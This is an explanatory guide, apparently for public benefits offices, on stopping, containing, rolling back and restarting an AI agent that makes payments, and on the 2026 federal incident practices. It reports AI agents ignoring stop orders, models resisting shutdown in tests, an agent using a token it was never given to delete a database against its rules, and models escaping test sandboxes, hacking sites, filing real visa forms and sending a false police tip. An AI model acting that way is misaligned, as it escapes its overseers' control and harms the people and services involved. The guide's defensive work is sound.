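| Pause the task queue | Claims the agent hasn't started | Claims already in progress |
| Revoke its credentials | New requests to the systems they open | Payments already submitted; access through any other credential the agent finds |
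| Block its network | Contact with other systems | Work on its own machine; jobs already handed to other systems |
| End its processes | The agent's own program | Sub-agents and submitted payments; a scheduler may also restart the program |
| Stop its sub-agents | The helpers the office knows about | Any helper that is missing from the list or runs at a supplier |

Telling the agent to stop is the weakest option. Crane describes a December 2025 case where a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team publicly acknowledged a critical bug in how the tool enforced its limits. An agent stuck in a loop may never process the message. Some AI models have also interfered with shutdown in tests.

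The means of stopping an agent therefore have to be outside it. In the benefits office, the payment system could check a switch before every payment and refuse to pay if the switch is off or unreadable. Only staff would have the credential to change the switch. If the agent could change the switch, restart its own processes or issue itself a new credential, the office would again depend on the model to follow instructions.

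Revoking the payment credential is often the best first step, since the agent's other work can continue. But the PocketOS agent used a token that nobody had meant to give it, so revoking only its assigned credentials would not have been enough. The payment system should be able to block the agent by its identity, whichever token it uses. Some systems check a token only when a session begins, or accept it until it expires, so the office has to test whether revocation takes effect.

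For a payment fault, a sensible order would be to block payments, pause the queue, stop the sub-agents, copy the logs and the agent's working memory, and then end the processes, because ending them earlier could destroy evidence of what went wrong. But if the agent were deleting records or sending personal data to a stranger, staff should cut its network connection immediately, even if they lose some evidence.

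### Leaving claims in a safe state

Suppose the agent pays the man $900 for his rent and then marks his claim as paid. If the office stops it between these two steps, the claim still looks unpaid, and the agent may pay him again after a restart. If the agent marks the claim first instead, a stop between the steps could leave a record of a payment he never received.

The office can prevent the double payment by giving each award a unique reference and having the payment system reject a second request with that reference. For changes within one database, programmers can use a transaction, which makes either all of the changes or none of them. If the agent stops while replacing the man's address, the database keeps the complete old address instead of a new street with an old postcode. A transaction can't undo actions outside the database, such as posting a letter.

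The safe state also depends on what has gone wrong. Payments should stop if the agent is paying strangers, but if it is wrongly cutting awards, they should continue at the last amount a clerk confirmed, because stopping them would make the harm worse. The office has to choose a safe state for each type of action before launch, when lawyers can check that the office is allowed to keep paying. It also needs a list of every claim that was in progress, so clerks can complete or reverse each one.

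### How many payments go out before the stop?

The number of payments an agent releases before it stops is its payment rate multiplied by the time the stop takes. If it releases two $900 payments a second and the stop takes 90 seconds, it makes 180 payments, totaling $162,000. If its credential lasts another 15 minutes and nobody can revoke it, the agent makes 1,800 payments, totaling $1.62 million.

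Two payments a second is about 29 times the agent's average pace of one claim every 14.4 seconds. The agent could reach that speed if it got stuck in a loop or released a day's awards in one batch. At that rate, it could pay out a week's claims in 83 minutes.

The table shows the effect of two safeguards, counting from the moment someone orders the stop.

| Arrangement | Stop takes 90 seconds | Credential lasts another 15 minutes |
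|---|---|---|
| Two payments a second | 180 payments | 1,800 payments |
| At most one payment every ten seconds | 9 payments | 90 payments |
| Two payments a second, held until 5 p.m. | 180 payments that staff can still cancel | 1,800 payments that staff can still cancel |

A limit of one payment every ten seconds would still allow 360 an hour, more than the 250 the agent needs on average. But a cap of 360 an hour with no shorter limit wouldn't reduce the 180 payments made in 90 seconds, because the agent could make all 360 in the first three minutes.

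The office also has to notice the fault. If that takes 20 minutes, the agent makes another 2,400 payments at two a second, far more than it makes during the 90-second stop. An automatic trigger can remove most of this delay. Suppose software blocks payments when it counts 20 within a minute, well above the usual four or so. The agent would reach that threshold in ten seconds, and if the block took another two seconds, about 24 payments would go out in total.

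This trigger would miss an agent that paid the wrong amounts at its normal speed. To catch this, the office would need other triggers, such as an unusual share of payments to new accounts or a jump in the average award. Each trigger can raise false alarms, especially when a change in the benefit rules causes a real jump in awards. A false alarm does less harm if it only holds payments until a clerk reviews them.

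Holding payments until 5 p.m. works like Railway's delay on deletions. The office has hours instead of seconds to find a fault, provided somebody checks the total before the deadline and the agent can't release the money early. But people in urgent need have to wait longer, so the office could let small emergency payments go out immediately, with a low daily cap on how many the agent can make.

Rate limits restrict how many actions an agent can take, regardless of the size of each one. One request deleted everything PocketOS had in the volume, so a limit of one request an hour would not have helped. For deletions and other bulk changes, the office should also limit how many records a single request can affect.

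### Undoing what the agent did

Rollback usually relies on a backup or a snapshot, which is a copy of the data at a particular moment. If the benefits office takes a snapshot at 9 a.m. and the agent randomly changes addresses from 10 until staff stop it at 11, they can restore the 9 a.m. copy. They would lose everything that clerks and claimants had correctly entered since 9. With only a three-month-old backup like PocketOS's, the office would lose its records of about 130,000 claims.

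The office could instead reverse only the agent's changes. This requires a log of the old value, the new value, the time and the agent's identity for every change. Software can then restore each old address unless someone has changed the record since the agent did. If the man corrected his own address at 10:30, an automatic reversal would replace the right address with an out-of-date one, so a clerk should review such cases.

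Rollback can also erase evidence. According to Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, a rollback undoes database changes, edits by the user and even the record of the conversation with the AI. Staff should therefore copy the logs to a separate system before they restore anything.

Restoring a snapshot cannot recall an email or recover money from a stranger's bank account. The office needs a compensating action in such cases, such as a correction letter, a request to the bank or an extra payment to someone it underpaid. Under Canada's guidance on recoverability, departments should plan for these actions before launch.

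The office should keep backups in a separate place, under credentials that neither the agent nor its usual administrators use. It should also practise restoring them, because an untested backup may be incomplete or take days to load. A useful exercise is to run the agent on invented claims, order a stop without warning and count how many test payments still go through. The time the agent takes to stop may be very different from the 90 seconds in the plan.

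### When stopping does more harm than the fault

If the office stops the agent completely, about 2,000 people a day have to wait. At 20 minutes a claim, handling a day's claims by hand would take 667 hours, or 83 clerks working eight hours each. Five clerks could decide only 120 a day. After two weeks, the backlog would be 18,800 claims, and some of the people waiting might have lost their homes.

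Robert Saul (2026), who leads an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to draw up a decision tree in advance, covering what they can isolate without breaking the service and what harm doing nothing could cause. Suppose the agent misreads every handwritten payslip, and 5% of claims include one. The office could send those 100 claims a day to its five clerks and let the agent continue with the other 1,900. That would be much better than stopping everything, as long as the office had evidence that the fault affected only handwritten payslips. If it didn't know how far the fault extended, it should at least stop payments and refusals until it had checked a sample.

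A complete stop requires a simpler fallback for providing the service until the agent is running again. The office could keep paying existing awards at the last confirmed amount, using a fixed-rule program that doesn't depend on the agent. Clerks would take new claims in order of urgency, starting with people who face eviction. If the law allows provisional payments, new claimants could receive a standard amount until a clerk works out the correct one. Some of these payments would be too high, so the office should tell people at the start whether they might have to repay the difference.

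The fallback needs its own data. The rental firms could rebuild their bookings only because some of the information also existed in payment, calendar and email systems. A benefits office could save a daily list of names, amounts and payment dates where the agent can't change it. The list would be sensitive, so it would also need strong protection.

Someone also has to be willing to order the stop. John Strand, the owner of Black Hills Information Security, told Security Magazine that an incident plan should define who may shut down network access and what political protection they have. A clerk who stops 2,000 payments because of a false alarm will face complaints the same day, while the harm from waiting may stay hidden for weeks. If managers punish clerks for reasonable false alarms, clerks will wait too long. The office could let any trained clerk block payments for an hour and require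 the accountable owner to decide what happens next.

### The October 2026 key practices

The US government's most detailed advice on such incidents is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI. The practices are voluntary, and the agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents, and NSA (2026) strongly encourages everyone who uses these systems to adopt them.

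The advice followed a series of failures at AI companies. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others disclosed over the summer that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations or websites.

In two incidents, an AI developer's agents acted on government services. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. In July, a model in another Anthropic test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. There seems to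 be no well-documented case of an agency's own agent destroying live public records.

The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. A near-miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. If an attacker directed the agent, for example through prompt injection, the agencies don't treat the agent's actions as the primary cause of a control incident. An incident can also be a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target.

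| Event | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| An agent finds a forgotten token and deletes a database against its rules, as at PocketOS | Control incident and cybersecurity incident |
| Hidden text in a payslip makes the benefits agent send records to a stranger | Cybersecurity incident |
| The benefits agent tries to use a forgotten token, but the payment system refuses it | Probably a control near-miss |
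| The benefits agent misreads thousands of payslips and pays the wrong amounts | Probably neither, because it stayed within its task and permissions |

The misread payslips are probably the most likely of these events in a benefits office, and they could harm more people than the others. In May, NIST's *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed separate work on a wider category of harm from AI misuse and malfunction, including hallucinations and operational failures. But the planned work would concentrate on national security and public safety, so it might still leave out wrongly calculated benefits. An agency should therefore write its own definition of an incident that includes large numbers of wrong decisions, even if the agent broke no rule.

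The ten practices cover five stages.

| Stage | Key practices | A possible step in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; prepare staff | Agree which faults stop payments automatically |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; test and secure the monitors | Plant an unusual test payment and see whether anyone gets an alert |
| Respond | Collect and analyse evidence; limit and shut down the activity | Copy the logs and block payments |
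| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting | Remove the forgotten token and search for others |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify government; inform the public | Tell claimants what happened and how to get a correction |

Much of the preparation repeats established security advice, such as least privilege and a strict allowlist for network access. NIST, NSA and CISA add that organisations should expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit" weaknesses and configuration mistakes. The PocketOS agent did this when it found a token in an unrelated file. The agencies also recommend discarding infrastructure after one use, so that an agent can't leave files or programs behind for its next task.

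Organisations should prepare ways to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly, along with a policy that software can enforce automatically in defined situations. They should score the severity of incidents, run drills and give outsiders a way to report problems. The benefits office could use severity scores to decide in advance that one wrong letter goes to a clerk the next day, while ten payments to the same new account trigger an immediate block on all payments.

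Detection is harder when an agent produces more activity than people can read. Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation organisation METR, told Congress that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, according to Johnson. The guidance cautions against relying on AI alone. Detection is easier for a benefits office because it can check payments against a fixed list of approved awards without using AI.

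### Conditions for restarting

After a stop, managers will want the service back quickly, especially if claims are piling up. Hoefer explains that under the practices, organisations should preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting. The logs should be hard to tamper with, and an after-action report should record the results.

The agent's failure to follow its rules was only part of the root cause at PocketOS. The token also had too much power, the API deleted data immediately, and the backups were on the same volume as the original data. A newer model might have followed the rules, but these weaknesses would still have been there when the next mistake happened.

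The benefits office could restart its agent in steps:

1. Clerks complete or reverse every half-finished claim, and the office replaces any credential the agent may have exposed.
2. Staff reproduce the fault, correct it and rerun the claims that failed along with the usual tests.
3. They run another timed stop, to confirm that the improved controls work.
4. The accountable owner and a senior executive read the findings and approve the restart in writing.
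5. The agent begins with 500 claims a week and a low payment cap, and clerks check every result.

According to Johnson, under the guidance, executives should be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after learning about the risks. This makes sense for a restart, when there is time to think, but an emergency stop can't wait for executives. If a clerk needed 15 minutes to reach a director, the agent could make 1,800 payments in the meantime. One trained person should be able to stop the agent, and restarting it should require several people. The EU's high-risk rules will require public authorities to suspend a system that may present a serious risk.

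### Reporting an incident

The key practices are voluntary, but US agencies already have binding duties. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* explain that federal law requires civilian executive agencies to notify CISA of information security incidents, including those in contractor-run systems. If an AI agent handling federal benefits deleted claimants' records without authority, the agency would probably have to report it. The duty is less clear if the agent only miscalculated awards. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) give agencies standard procedures for coordinating a response and recovering from an incident.

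AI companies also face growing pressure to report incidents. In October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then asked Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, to design a reporting process, according to Hoefer.

Reports of near-misses can help agencies find a weakness before it causes harm. If three benefits offices reported that their agents had tried to use forgotten tokens, a fourth could search for its own. But Hoefer warns that a record of what engineers knew, and when, is as useful to a plaintiff as to an investigator. In Australia, documents that the Robodebt inquiry made public supported the victims' second claim for compensation. A government has a weaker case than a company for keeping such records secret, since claimants may need them to get a decision corrected. It could protect employees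 who report mistakes from punishment and still give the evidence to those harmed.

### What about the people affected?

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is partly fair. The practices recommend setting up channels for outsiders to report incidents and coordinating with the parties affected. But they are written from the developer's perspective, and outsiders can't use a reporting channel if they don't know that an agent caused their problem.

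Anthropic's model submitted the false tip in July, the company detected it in late September, and the Philadelphia police learned of it in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it, during which officers could have been investigating a crime that never happened.

Public bodies can prepare for incidents that start elsewhere. SANS, a security training organisation, asks organisations whether their plans cover a supplier's internal test that breaches their systems, including whom to call, what to request and what they owe their customers. A benefits office could add these points to its contract with the supplier and require notice within hours. It should also ask for the supplier's logs, since the office's own logs might show only an ordinary visitor filling in a form.

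Claimants are third parties too, and they have less power than a police department or a software company. If the agent sends the man's $900 to a stranger, the office's incident team may close the case once it has blocked the agent and restored the database, even though he still can't pay his rent. The response plan should assign someone to find everyone the fault affected, pay them what the office owes, and write to their landlords if the mistake has put them in arrears.
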